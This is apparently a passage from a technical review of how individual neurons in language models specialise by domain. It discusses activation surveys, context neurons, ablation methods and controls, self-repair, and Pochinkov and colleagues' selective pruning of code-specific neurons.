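More importantly, most current models use smooth activation functions where OPT uses ReLU. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, examined neurons whose values before the nonlinearity have an unusually non-Gaussian distribution. One such neuron in Pythia 1.4B strongly separates grammatical words such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten pairs of tokens that it separated most, both values were negative, so a survey that counted only positive values would have recorded the neuron as inactive on both tokens.

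The negative values affect how well the models predict text. When Kong and colleagues set them to zero in the 2% of neurons per layer with the most unusual distributions, perplexity doubled in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In Qwen3 8B, perplexity doubled when they did this to 5% of neurons per layer. Recording only whether each neuron is on or off, which worked for OPT, would miss the information in these negative values in all three models.

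### Neurons that track the context

Voita and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to particular tokens. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, instead searched for neurons that could predict given properties of the text. They tested over 100 properties in seven Pythia models, which ranged from 12,288 to 524,288 neurons. They used sparse probes, which are simple classifiers limited to the activations of k neurons. With k = 1, the search finds the single neuron that best predicts the property.

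One study averaged each neuron's activation over a sequence and trained a probe to predict a label for the whole text from these averages. The labels covered nine European languages in parliamentary proceedings, nine programming languages on GitHub, and nine sources within the Pile, such as patents and medical abstracts. The study found neurons that were active almost exclusively in one context, including one for French, one for the programming language Go and one for US patents. Most of these neurons were in the middle layers.

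Gurnee and colleagues also compared activations on the same token across contexts, because an average over a sequence can't distinguish a Go neuron from a detector of some token that is common in Go. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but one neuron in the seventh layer of Pythia 1B was active on it in Go and inactive on it in other languages, so the neuron wasn't simply detecting that token.

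The contexts didn't always match the human labels, however. The French neuron was also active on French names in text in other languages. Many code neurons were inactive inside comments, the ordinary-language notes in a program. A neuron that detected whether a document was a program should have stayed active there. Comments also complicate domain averages for code, because they lower the average of a neuron that is very active on the code itself.

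In the early layers, Gurnee and colleagues found mostly polysemantic neurons. Many neurons seemed to detect a two-word phrase such as "social security" almost perfectly when tested against text with only one of the two words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three of these neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, so several neurons together represented the phrase, which a survey that scores neurons one at a time would miss.

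This is compatible with the token detectors found in OPT's early layers. OPT-66B has 64 layers of 36,864 feed-forward neurons, about 2.4 million in total, so its 5,351 token detectors are about 0.2% of them. The models also use different nonlinearities, and detecting a two-word phrase is harder than detecting a single token.

Later work showed that context neurons can appear much earlier in a network. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found them in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, and did so almost entirely from the weights. The method relies on six first-layer attention heads that spread their attention broadly over the preceding text. For these heads, the total over all positions by which softmax divides is fairly stable from text to text, so Gibson measured it on one "calibration text" and treated it as a constant. The heads'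 combined contribution to a neuron's input is then approximately

Σ_i w_i · c(t_i)

where t_i is the token at position i, w_i is a weight that depends on the position, and c(t) is a fixed number for each token in the vocabulary. To find neurons that are sensitive to context, Gibson looked for those with large values of c for at least 20 tokens. The current token was always " the", so differences in the current token could not account for the results.

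One neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. "UK", "London", "favour" and "centre" raise its input, while "color", "center", "Texas" and "GOP" lower it. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religious texts or code. The Commonwealth neuron was inactive on the calibration text, so the method can find neurons that are not active on that text. Across 1,000 web texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the heads' actual contribution. It was less accurate on texts with an unusual proportion of common words, such as the Bible, where it consistently underestimated the contribution to the religion neuron.

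Gibson's formula is a weighted word count, which makes it hard to distinguish detecting tokens from detecting a context. Both the spelling "colour" and the place name "London" raise the Commonwealth neuron's input. In an American newspaper article about London, the place name would therefore raise the input while the American spelling would lower it. Changing only the spelling of an article would help show whether the neuron responds to spelling or subject matter. Gibson didn't extend the method to models with rotary position embeddings, such as Pythia and the LLaMA family.

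Operations are harder to find by recording activations, because the researcher has to know which operation to look for and where in the text it happens. Voita and colleagues mention that individual neurons in recurrent networks, an older design, tracked line lengths, brackets and quotation marks. A transformer neuron that tracked brackets would be active across many kinds of text, so a search for neurons active only on code would probably miss it.

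### Surveys of the strongest activations

Another kind of survey collects the passages that activate each neuron most strongly, as Geva and colleagues did, and leaves readers to work out what the passages have in common. A public dataset does this for all 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Llama 3 8B. Its creators ran 4 million segments of educational web text through the model and, for each neuron, kept the 32 segments with the highest activation at a fixed position. In the lower layers, some neurons respond to a single word or part of a word. In the higher layers, some respond to more abstract patterns, such as the removal of something unpleasant (layer 15) or intelligent, successful people (layer 24).

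This agrees, in a much larger gated model, with Geva and colleagues' finding that patterns become less shallow in higher layers. But the 32 passages are only 0.0008% of the segments, all from one kind of source, so they can't show how active a neuron typically is on code or on Spanish. The dataset keeps only the highest values, so it also omits a neuron's large negative activations.

Looking only at a neuron's top examples can hide what it mostly responds to. Gurnee and colleagues describe an early neuron in Pythia 70M that responds to many unrelated phrases. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those examples might have concluded that the neuron specialised in German.

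Good classification scores can mislead in a similar way. Another of their neurons predicted whether a token was in the title of a scientific paper, with an F1 score above 0.95. (F1 is high only when a classifier finds most of the targets and raises few false alarms.) But less than half of the neuron's activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. Headings are so rare among randomly chosen tokens that they hardly affected the score. This is a particular problem for claims about domains, because the texts surveyed may contain few examples of whatever else a neuron responds to.

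### Domains in models that read images

In *MMNeuron*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of entropy score as LAPE to two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. Both models convert an image into vectors and feed these, with the question, into the language model Vicuna-7B. The five domains were everyday scenes, medicine, documents, driving, and satellite or aerial images. LLaVA-NeXT has about 454,700 neurons, including those that process the image, and the survey used around 20 million tokens.

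Huo and colleagues keep only the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, so their finding that fewer than 1% are domain-specific is a consequence of their method. The distribution of those neurons across domains and layers is more informative. In LLaVA-NeXT's language model, 2,120 neurons were specific to satellite and aerial images, 1,536 to driving, 915 to medicine, 683 to everyday scenes and 423 to documents. Satellite images and driving also had the most domain-specific neurons in InstructBLIP's language model. In both models, the number of these neurons fell sharply after a point in the intermediate layers and rose again near the output.

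Many of these neurons belong to more than one domain. Across all parts of LLaVA-NeXT, the counts for the five domains add up to 7,082, but the selected 1% of the model's neurons is only about 4,547. Each selected neuron is therefore counted in more than one and a half domains on average.

A larger count is also hard to interpret. Huo and colleagues suggest that a domain with more domain-specific neurons may be more demanding for the model, and that more training data on a domain may leave it with fewer. The format of the data could also affect the count. Each driving question came with several images, so a neuron that responded to the presence of multiple images might have counted as a driving neuron. Asking driving questions with one image, and questions from another domain with several, would test this.

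### Whether the model uses the difference

The conclusions a recording can support depend on which part of the model it came from. *SEAP*, by Liang, Wang and colleagues, found that in LLaMA2-7B, two datasets for the same type of task, such as code or mathematics, produced similar patterns of activity, while different types of task produced different ones. One axis of the paper's heatmaps is labelled "neuron index", but the values are normalised coordinates of the residual stream, taken from the vector that enters each feed-forward layer. The heatmaps therefore don't show whether the feed-forward neurons specialise by domain.

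Even recording the right values can show only that a neuron is selective, not that it is necessary. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that indicated a person's sex, occupation or whether the person was alive. Removing individual neurons while the model answered questions about those facts had very little effect. They suggest that the model may have computed the fact earlier and these neurons only responded to it, or that other neurons served the same function.

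The context neurons did affect the model's predictions. In Pythia 70M, setting a single French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and left the loss in other contexts almost unchanged. If the original loss was 3 nats, that is a rise of 0.24 nats, or 27% in perplexity. In Pythia 6.9B, removing one context neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%, or about 0.6% in perplexity from the same starting loss. The larger model has over 40 times as many neurons, so others may well carry the same information. If so, removing them one at a time would not show how much the model depends on them together.

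## How ablation tests a claim of specialisation

Gurnee and colleagues ran a small ablation experiment when they set a French neuron to zero and compared the loss on French with the loss on other text. Testing whether a set of neurons specialises in a domain takes more steps, and a mistake in any of them can produce a false finding.

### Running the experiment

Suppose the claim is that 2% of a model's neurons specialise in code. Researchers choose these neurons from one sample of text, for instance by ranking all neurons by code share. They then run the model on new text, overwriting the chosen neurons' activations with replacement values and letting the rest of the model run as usual. They measure loss or accuracy on every domain, because if the claim is right, the model should get worse on code and little worse elsewhere. They then repeat the measurement with a control set of other neurons.

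Testing the ablation on text that was not used to rank the neurons helps avoid overstating their specialisation. If half the code sample used for ranking came from one project, the highest-ranked neurons might respond to that project's variable names. Deleting them would then worsen the model's predictions far more on that sample than on other programs.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran this kind of experiment on feed-forward neurons in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks included two-digit addition, true-or-false logic and science questions. For each task, they used 1,000 examples to choose neurons and 200 others to measure accuracy. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the answer instead of by activity, but the rest of the procedure would be the same for either ranking. A neuron entered the task's set if it ranked in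 the top 10% on at least half of those 1,000 examples. In Gemma 2 2B, the average set had 2,242 neurons, just under 1% of the total.

### What to put in place of the activation

There are several common choices for the replacement value:

- zero ablation: zero
- mean ablation: the neuron's average over a reference dataset
- resample ablation: the neuron's value on another input, drawn at random
- alternative-input ablation (more often called counterfactual ablation): the neuron's value on a partner input that differs from the original only in the information under study

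For the logic task, Li and Subramani made partner inputs by changing one word to flip the answer, for example turning "true or false" into "true and false". It's much harder to find a partner that matches a Python function in every respect except being code.

Setting a neuron's activation to zero is the simplest form of ablation, but it can do damage unrelated to the information the neuron carries. Suppose neuron C has an activation of 2.1 on half of all tokens and 1.9 on the rest. Its mean is 2.0, and its only information is whether it is 0.1 above or below that mean. If its output vector is v, it adds about 2.0 · v to the residual stream at every position, and later layers rely on this constant. Zero ablation removes the constant along with the information, shifting the residual stream by 1.9 or 2.1 times v. The loss could then rise on every domain, which would make C look important to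 all of them. Mean ablation avoids this by setting C to 2.0, which removes the information with a shift of only 0.1 times v.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such differences on a single scale. For an original input and its partner, they define the dose of a replacement value r as

λ = 2(m − r) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two inputs, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original's. The original activation has a dose of +1 and the partner's has −1. At 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes the two inputs. If C is 2.1 on the original and 1.9 on the partner, mean ablation gives a dose of 0, and zero ablation gives 2 × 2.0 / (−0.2) = −20.

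When mean ablation tests a claim about a domain, the result depends on which dataset supplies the mean. Suppose a neuron marks text as code by activating at 3.0 on every code token and at zero on every English token. Replacing its activation with its average over code changes nothing on code, so the neuron looks useless there. This ablation tests only whether the neuron's *variation* within code matters. Replacing the activation with its average over English sets it to zero, which removes the mark and tests whether the neuron's overall level on code matters.

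### How much the choice matters

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared zero, mean and resample ablation with their own proposal, peak ablation, which uses the neuron's most common value. They deleted neurons at random in steps of 10%. With half of the neurons gone, next-token accuracy was as follows:

| Replacement value | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
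|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1% | 60.1% |
| Peak | 44.5% | 51.3% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Resample | 26.0–29.9% | 17.9–27.0% |

Resampling did by far the most harm, but its replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, so they were probably poorly matched to the real input. The other three methods did similar amounts of harm, and their order changed between models. In RoBERTa with 90% of neurons deleted, accuracy was 11.2% with zero ablation and 6.4% with peak ablation.

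This experiment concerned neurons inside attention heads. Most of these have activations spread evenly around zero, so their mean and peak values are both close to zero. Feed-forward neurons often have lopsided distributions, whose mean can be far from zero. Pochinkov and colleagues also chose neurons at random, so their results show how much each method disturbs a model in general but provide little evidence about removing one ability.

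Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two sources of harm. *Deletion* is the loss of the information that the component carried. *Spoofing* is the harm from the replacement value itself, which may make the later layers treat the text as if it were some other text, or put them in a state that never occurred in training. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they search for the constant that raises the loss least:

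a* = argmin over a of E[ L(M(x with the component set to a), M(x)) ]

Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction, L is the loss, and E averages over inputs from the task. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than a*. Resampling, for instance, uses many different constants, and their average damage can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

They tested this in GPT-2 Small on a task called indirect object identification, where the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from spoofing.

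These components were attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, so the figures may differ for single neurons. Optimal ablation is also awkward for comparing domains. The best constant may differ between code and Spanish, and fitting one for each would mean measuring the two domains on two differently altered models.

Li and Subramani's comparison, the most relevant for feed-forward neurons, is more reassuring. They repeated their experiments with mean ablation, and the accuracy drops correlated with those under zero ablation at 0.86 for one method of ranking neurons and 0.80 for the other. However, they took their averages from altered inputs for the same task, so a neuron that only signalled which task was being performed would have kept its usual value.

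### Choosing a fair control

Deleting 2,000 neurons of any kind may do some harm. The basic control is therefore a random set of the same size. Li and Subramani draw theirs from outside the chosen set and define necessity as

(accuracy with control neurons removed − accuracy with chosen neurons removed) / accuracy of the intact model

If the intact model scores 80%, the control 76% and the ablated model 40%, necessity is 0.45. In their experiments, the average necessity for neurons was 0.49 or 0.50, depending on the ranking method.

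A random set may still be too weak a control, because neurons chosen for their activity on code are usually more active on code than the average neuron. Suppose the size of a neuron's contribution to the residual stream on code, |a_i| times the length of v_i, averages 0.5 for the chosen neurons and 0.05 for the random ones. Zeroing the chosen neurons then disturbs the residual stream much more, and could do more harm for that reason alone.

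A stricter control matches the two sets for activation size. For each chosen neuron, researchers pick another from the same layer that contributes a similar amount on code but has no preference for code over other text. If removing the matched neurons damages performance on code just as much, a neuron's preference for code doesn't help to predict how much performance on code depends on it. Li and Subramani match their control for the number and type of components but not for activation size.

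### Double dissociation

Even with a good control, damage to one domain can be ambiguous. Suppose removing the code neurons raises the loss by 0.90 nats on code and 0.05 on Spanish. These neurons may specialise in code, or performance on code may be easier to damage, perhaps because exact syntax leaves less room for error than ordinary prose.

Removing the Spanish neurons as well can settle this. An invented damage matrix might look like this:

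| Neurons removed | Rise in loss on code | Rise in loss on Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Code neurons | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Spanish neurons | 0.04 | 0.60 |

This pattern is a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology. Removing the code neurons or the Spanish neurons harms their own domain and not the other. If code were just fragile, removing the Spanish neurons would have harmed it too. The most useful comparisons are within each column, because they are valid even if a rise of 0.1 nats means something different in the two domains. Loss on code rises by 0.90 nats when the code neurons are removed, against 0.04 when the Spanish neurons are removed. Loss on Spanish rises by 0.60 nats without the Spanish neurons, against 0.05 without the code neurons.

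Li and Subramani's *specificity gap* works in the same way. It is how much a task's accuracy drops when its own neurons are removed, minus the average drop when another task's neurons are removed instead. For feed-forward neurons, the gap averaged 29 or 27 percentage points under zero ablation, depending on the ranking method, and 36 or 31 under mean ablation. For whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, it was 0.7 or 5.4 points under zero ablation.

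Removing a task's own neurons can reduce its accuracy much more than removing another task's neurons, even when both do harm. In Gemma 2 2B, addition lost all of its accuracy when its own neurons were removed, and the three multiple-choice tasks lost 55–72% of theirs. But these four tasks still lost 26–31% of their accuracy when another task's neurons were removed, so the dissociation was only partial.

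Ablation is also informative only if the model's score on the task can fall. The same model scored about 51% on the logic task, which has two possible answers, so it was already near chance and no ablation could have lowered its score much.

### Why an important neuron can seem unimportant

Removing a neuron may do little harm because other parts of the model compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed such compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the logit of the model's top token. They then replaced that output with the layer's output on 15 other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

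Ablating a layer should lower the top token's logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, because ablation can also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller. In one example, after the researchers ablated the attention layer in block 18, the attention layer in block 20 contributed much more than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Some later feed-forward layers that had been lowering the top token's logit also lowered it less after the ablation. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so it had not been trained to work with parts missing.

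McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, but single neurons can also compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes part of this compensation to small sets of feed-forward neurons and gives a simple example. An early component adds x to a logit, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, leaving 0.3x. Deleting the early component also removes the later one's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x even though no other component has taken over the early one's work.

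Ahmad and colleagues argue that most self-repair is of this kind. They asked four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true. In each model, one or two feed-forward neurons carried 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. The experimenters moved these neurons through a range of doses and measured the contributions of later neurons and other directions whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth or falsehood. The contributions approximately followed

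E(λ) = own + γλ

where γ is a constant for each neuron or direction, and "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the dose. Of the 81 that they tested, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and in 52 of these it was negative. A negative γ means that the neuron opposes the signal in proportion to its strength, even in the intact model. If a backup neuron had been waiting for a failure, its contribution would have stayed flat and then risen once the signal was weak enough. A straight line fitted to three doses predicted intermediate ones well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

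The line holds only for doses between −1 and +1. Zero ablation of neuron C would be a dose of −20, far outside that range, so the formula could not be used to calculate the amount of compensation. The evidence also comes from a single task, and from neurons and directions chosen for their connection with words for truth. It shows a mechanism that could hide a domain neuron's importance, but not how often this happens.

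Ablation can also miss necessary neurons because examples from the same domain depend on different ones. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the neurons shared by at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the important neurons on a typical example. For indirect object identification, removing the shared neurons left accuracy unchanged. They then tested learned features instead of neurons in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the 256 shared features also left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top 10% lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. The shared features probably represented the sentence template, and the features that identified the correct name varied from example to example.

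### Why general disruption can look like specialisation

A double dissociation is less surprising when researchers choose neurons by their activity. Neurons chosen because they are much more active on code than on Spanish contribute little on Spanish. If their average contribution is 0.5 on code and 0.02 on Spanish, zero ablation changes it 25 times as much on code as on Spanish. Performance on code would probably suffer more even if these neurons carried no useful information. The reverse is true of neurons chosen for Spanish, so a double dissociation could appear.

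Two further tests would help here, the matched control, which disturbs code by a similar amount, and replacing the code neurons' activations with their averages over code. If the damage disappears in the second test, the model depended only on a steady contribution from those neurons, not on how their activations varied from token to token.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, provide an example of the need for a control. They trained small models to label names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked neurons by how differently each one behaved on place names, then set the weights of the top half to zero. Judging by their numbering, these "neurons" were probably coordinates of each layer's output, not feed-forward neurons.

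In DistilBERT, ablating the neurons reduced the F1 score by about 95% for place names and 96% for all types of name (from 0.937 to 0.034). The large drops look like strong evidence that the neurons mattered, but because the two drops were so similar, they aren't evidence that the neurons specialised in places.

Lo and colleagues report a random control for a second model, DistilGPT2, in which removing random neurons did more damage than removing the chosen ones. Removing the half of the neurons ranked highest for place names lowered F1 from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. They take the drop to 0.385 as confirmation that they had removed important features, but the larger drop in the random control suggests that their ranking had picked out neurons that mattered less than average.

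### When the ability comes back

The experiment mainly tested what happens when a model is retrained after losing neurons. DistilBERT recovered quickly. Its F1 score rose from 0.034 to 0.915 after two passes through the training data, and to 0.928 after eight. The original score was 0.937.

After retraining, the neurons that responded most to place names were in different layers. The share of remaining neurons that responded strongly to place names fell from 22% before the deletion to 9% after retraining in the last layer, and rose from 14% to 20% in layer 4. Neurons that began responding to place names tended to have responded to something similar before. One neuron in layer 5, whose strongest tokens had included "Bronze" and "Egyptian", came to respond to "Damascus", "Maltese" and "Palestinian" as well.

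Recovery of this kind is consistent with a finding that the neurons were necessary, because the model did lose the ability when they were ablated. But it is evidence that the ability can also exist outside those neurons, which matters a great deal to anyone who deletes neurons to permanently remove a harmful skill.

Recovery after retraining reveals more when the ability is hard to learn from scratch. DistilBERT had learned to label names in three passes through the same data, so recovering most of its score in two passes is only a little faster. Regaining a skill from far less data than it took to learn would be much stronger evidence that the deletion had left most of the skill in place. A fair test would give the same retraining to a comparable model that never had the skill. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest measuring how much retraining their pruned models need to recover, to tell how fundamentally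 a behaviour is gone, but they did not try it because retraining large models is expensive.

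## Removing code neurons: the selective pruning studies

*Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 post about Meta's OPT models, proposes a test for whether a model has a separate part for writing code. If it does, deleting everything else should make the model continue a passage of Shakespeare with program code. The post only compared the vectors that OPT's layers produced for four news articles, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code. In some layers, texts of the same kind produced similar vectors, but the comparison gave no strong evidence for or against separate parts.

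In 2023, Nicholas Pochinkov deleted the neurons that seemed most specific to code and measured what the model could still do. He began with OPT and Galactica, Meta's language model for science. Pochinkov and Schoots then extended the experiments to more models, and Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, applied the method to Mistral 7B, using 19 datasets.

### Score, delete, repeat

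To remove coding ability, Pochinkov and Schoots used programs from GitHub as the forget set and the Pile, without its GitHub portion, as the retain set. They then repeated three steps:

1. Score every feed-forward neuron by the ratio of its mean absolute activation on the forget set to that on the retain set.
2. Delete the 2% of neurons with the highest ratios, by setting their input weights, output weights and biases to zero.
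3. Measure the pruned model's accuracy and perplexity on both sets, then return to step 1.

Each round of pruning deletes about 10,500 of OPT-6.7B's 524,288 feed-forward neurons, so none are left after 50 rounds. The model is useless by the end, so the interesting result is which ability it loses first.

The 2023 experiments were similar, but they ranked feed-forward neurons by activation frequency and left the code in the Pile, which made code and general text harder to separate.

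### Pruning trajectories

Pochinkov plotted each run as a curve, which he called a pruning trajectory. The horizontal axis shows accuracy on general text and the vertical axis shows accuracy on code, so the intact model is at the top right and the fully pruned model is near the bottom left. Deleting random neurons usually lowers both accuracies together, so the curve is roughly diagonal. If code had its own neurons, deleting them first would make the curve drop straight down until the model could no longer predict code, then run left along the bottom.

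He summarised each curve with a *separability percentage*:

separability = 100 × |1 − area|

The area under the curve is scaled so that a straight diagonal gives 1 and the maximum is 2, which is twice the ordinary area if both axes run from 0 to 1. Removing code perfectly gives 0, removing everything except code perfectly gives 2, and both count as 100% separable.

In models with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, Pochinkov's approximate results were:

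| What the pruning tried to separate | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| General text and code | 45–65% | 65–75% |
| Code and Python | 0–20% | 20–35% |

Larger models were more separable in both comparisons. In the smallest ones, trying to remove Python while keeping other code worked hardly better than deleting neurons at random. This isn't surprising, because Python shares much with other programming languages. The general code dataset also includes Python, so if Python stayed in the retain set, even a perfect method would have lowered the retain score by removing it.

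The separability percentage is a crude measure, as Pochinkov acknowledged. One problem is that very different curves can have the same area. Suppose one model can lose 60% of its accuracy on code without losing any on general text, after which its accuracy on both falls in proportion. Another loses 22.5% of its accuracy on both, then the rest of its accuracy on code with no further loss on general text. Both models are 60% separable, but the first would suit a developer who wants to weaken coding ability without affecting general text, and the second would suit one who wants to eliminate coding ability.

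The measure also covers the whole curve, including the later rounds, when the model is too damaged to be useful. Random pruning doesn't always give an exact diagonal, because one kind of text can be more fragile than the other, so a score of 20% could partly reflect that difference. Pochinkov suggested comparing each result with random pruning rather than an ideal diagonal, but the percentages above don't include that correction.

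Pruning in the other direction helps check whether code ability is simply more fragile. When Pochinkov removed general text ability and kept code ability, the areas showed broadly similar separation, at least in the larger models. This is a form of double dissociation, which the fragility of code ability alone could not produce. However, the removal of general text ability seemed to stall at some point. Pochinkov suspected that one reason was code comments, which require good English.

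### How much code ability the pruning removed

In the 2024 experiments, Pochinkov and Schoots reduced OPT-6.7B's accuracy on code by about 80%, while its accuracy on general text fell by about 20%. If the trajectory ran in a straight line from the intact model to this point, then in another to zero accuracy on both, its separability would be 60%.

Pruning that did less damage to general text also removed much less of the model's coding ability. When accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, accuracy on code had fallen by around 35%, leaving the model with about two thirds of its original score on code. There was no early stage in which the model lost its coding ability while keeping almost all of its accuracy on general text.

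The perplexity results are similar. Pruning raised perplexity 64-fold on code and doubled it on the Pile. This means loss rose by 4.16 nats on code and 0.69 on general text, a ratio of six to one. The effect is clearly selective, but doubling perplexity seriously degrades a general-purpose model. By comparison, Shazeer's switch from ReLU to SwiGLU changed perplexity by only about 4%.

Pochinkov and Schoots also measured accuracy excluding the 50 most common tokens, to check whether the pruned model had only stopped predicting very common code tokens, such as line breaks and brackets. For this measure, they counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the model's top ten. The pruning was slightly more selective by this measure, so the damage wasn't confined to the most common tokens.

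Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether pruning removed the model's knowledge about coding or its ability to handle text in the format of code files. Next-token accuracy on GitHub files depends on knowledge of programming and on familiarity with licence headers, naming conventions and layout. Asking the pruned model to explain a program in plain English, or to write a program for a task described in English, would help to distinguish the two.

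The selective damage is also weaker evidence of specialisation than it seems, because this ratio tends to select neurons that contribute little on general text. Pochinkov and Schoots compared their method with random pruning, but not with a control matched for activity on code. They tried compensating for each deleted neuron's mean activation, but report only that this worked badly for neurons in attention layers.

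Selective pruning also reduced toxic output. Deleting 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in LLaMA 2 7B reduced the share of toxic comments among 1,000 generated ones from 1.5% to zero. The model's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions sorted by academic subject, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. The starting rate amounts to only 15 comments, though, and another round of pruning of the same size could make this model collapse.

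### When deleting more neurons helps

In the 2023 experiments, accuracy sometimes rose after another round of pruning removed more neurons.

Pochinkov and Schoots saw something similar when they pruned OPT-1.3B in a single step. They scored the neurons once, in the intact model, and compared the effects of deleting the top 2%, 4%, 6% and so on. For small fractions, single-step pruning worked about as well as repeated scoring, or marginally better. For large fractions, accuracy on code sometimes improved as they deleted more neurons. Each set contained all the neurons in the smaller sets, so the additional deletions must have undone some of the damage.

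Pochinkov tentatively suggested that some of the deleted neurons suppress code tokens. Deleting neurons that promote code tokens, such as brackets, harms the model's predictions on code, but deleting neurons that suppress those tokens could partly reverse the harm. This would fit Ahmad and colleagues' finding that many later neurons counteract a signal in proportion to its strength. A neuron that suppresses code tokens can be most active on code, so a score based on absolute activation doesn't distinguish it from one that promotes them.

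In the 2023 experiments, the lowest score among the neurons selected for deletion usually fell gradually, because pruning had already removed the most selective neurons. At some point it suddenly jumped, which means the remaining neurons had become much more selective by the same measure. The loss of neurons in earlier layers had changed their inputs, although their own weights stayed the same.

A neuron's preference for code therefore depends partly on the rest of the network. These rebounds also mean that low accuracy after one round doesn't prove that the model has permanently lost the ability, since some of it can return without retraining.

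### Feed-forward neurons against attention neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots also tested whether code was easier to remove from feed-forward layers or from attention layers. An attention head computes a weighted average of vectors from earlier positions, and they treated each coordinate of that average as a neuron. They pruned each type separately and recorded the largest gap, over 50 rounds, between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on the Pile:

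| Neurons pruned | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |
| Difference | 31.2 | 10.7 | −0.4 | 16.8 |

Feed-forward pruning was more selective in OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa. In Pythia, attention pruning was slightly ahead in Pochinkov and Schoots' figures, although they write that feed-forward pruning was "only marginally more effective" there too. Feed-forward pruning leads by 38.7 to 37.4 when they leave out the 50 most common tokens, count the top ten predictions and stop after 20 steps. The two types are best regarded as tied in Pythia, especially since the table gives no error estimates and each entry is the best of 50 rounds.

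That alternative measure also increases the feed-forward advantage for Galactica, from 10.7 to 30.6. Under this measure, Galactica and OPT have the same figures for feed-forward neurons (65.6) and for whole attention heads (15.1), which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Pruning whole heads was much less selective than pruning neurons of either type in all three models tested.

The feed-forward advantage may come from the privileged basis that the nonlinearity creates, which attention neurons lack. Pochinkov and Schoots rotated the attention neurons' axes using singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding a matrix's main directions. The rotation barely changed the intact model's accuracy and didn't improve the pruning. That is roughly what one would expect if the original axes had no special meaning, although Pochinkov had earlier wondered if it meant they were already the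 right ones. The privileged basis can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia's feed-forward layers have a nonlinearity too.

### Was it dropout?

Pythia also had no dropout during training, while OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa all had a dropout rate of 0.1. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make models more redundant and therefore harder to separate. They found the opposite, and suggested that dropout makes neurons more task-specific and that adding it to individual attention neurons might make those more task-specific too.

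Switching neurons off at random could plausibly favour either specialisation or redundancy. If a feature depends on five neurons together and each has a 10% chance of being off, all five are on only 59% of the time. A feature that depends on one neuron is intact 90% of the time, which favours specialisation. But that feature vanishes completely in one step out of ten. If five neurons each carry a full copy, at least one copy almost always survives, which favours redundancy.

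Pochinkov and Schoots cite *Superposition and Dropout* (Pona, 2023), which found that dropout generally reduced superposition in toy networks, with an exception involving features of varying importance. Pona had not yet tested transformers and expected the effect there to be more complex.

The comparison between models can't settle the question, because Pythia, the only family without dropout, also differs from the others in other ways. The nonlinearity and biases are the easiest differences to rule out, because RoBERTa, like Pythia, uses GELU and has biases, yet its feed-forward neurons had a clear advantage. RoBERTa isn't a perfect comparison, though, since it fills in masked words using the text on both sides. OPT uses ReLU and Galactica has no biases, which could still affect the size of their advantages. In 2023, Pochinkov noticed that OPT-1.3B's scores were much more concentrated than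 Galactica's, with a few neurons that seemed particularly specific to code. He suspected that OPT's biases, most of them negative, were keeping neurons inactive by default.

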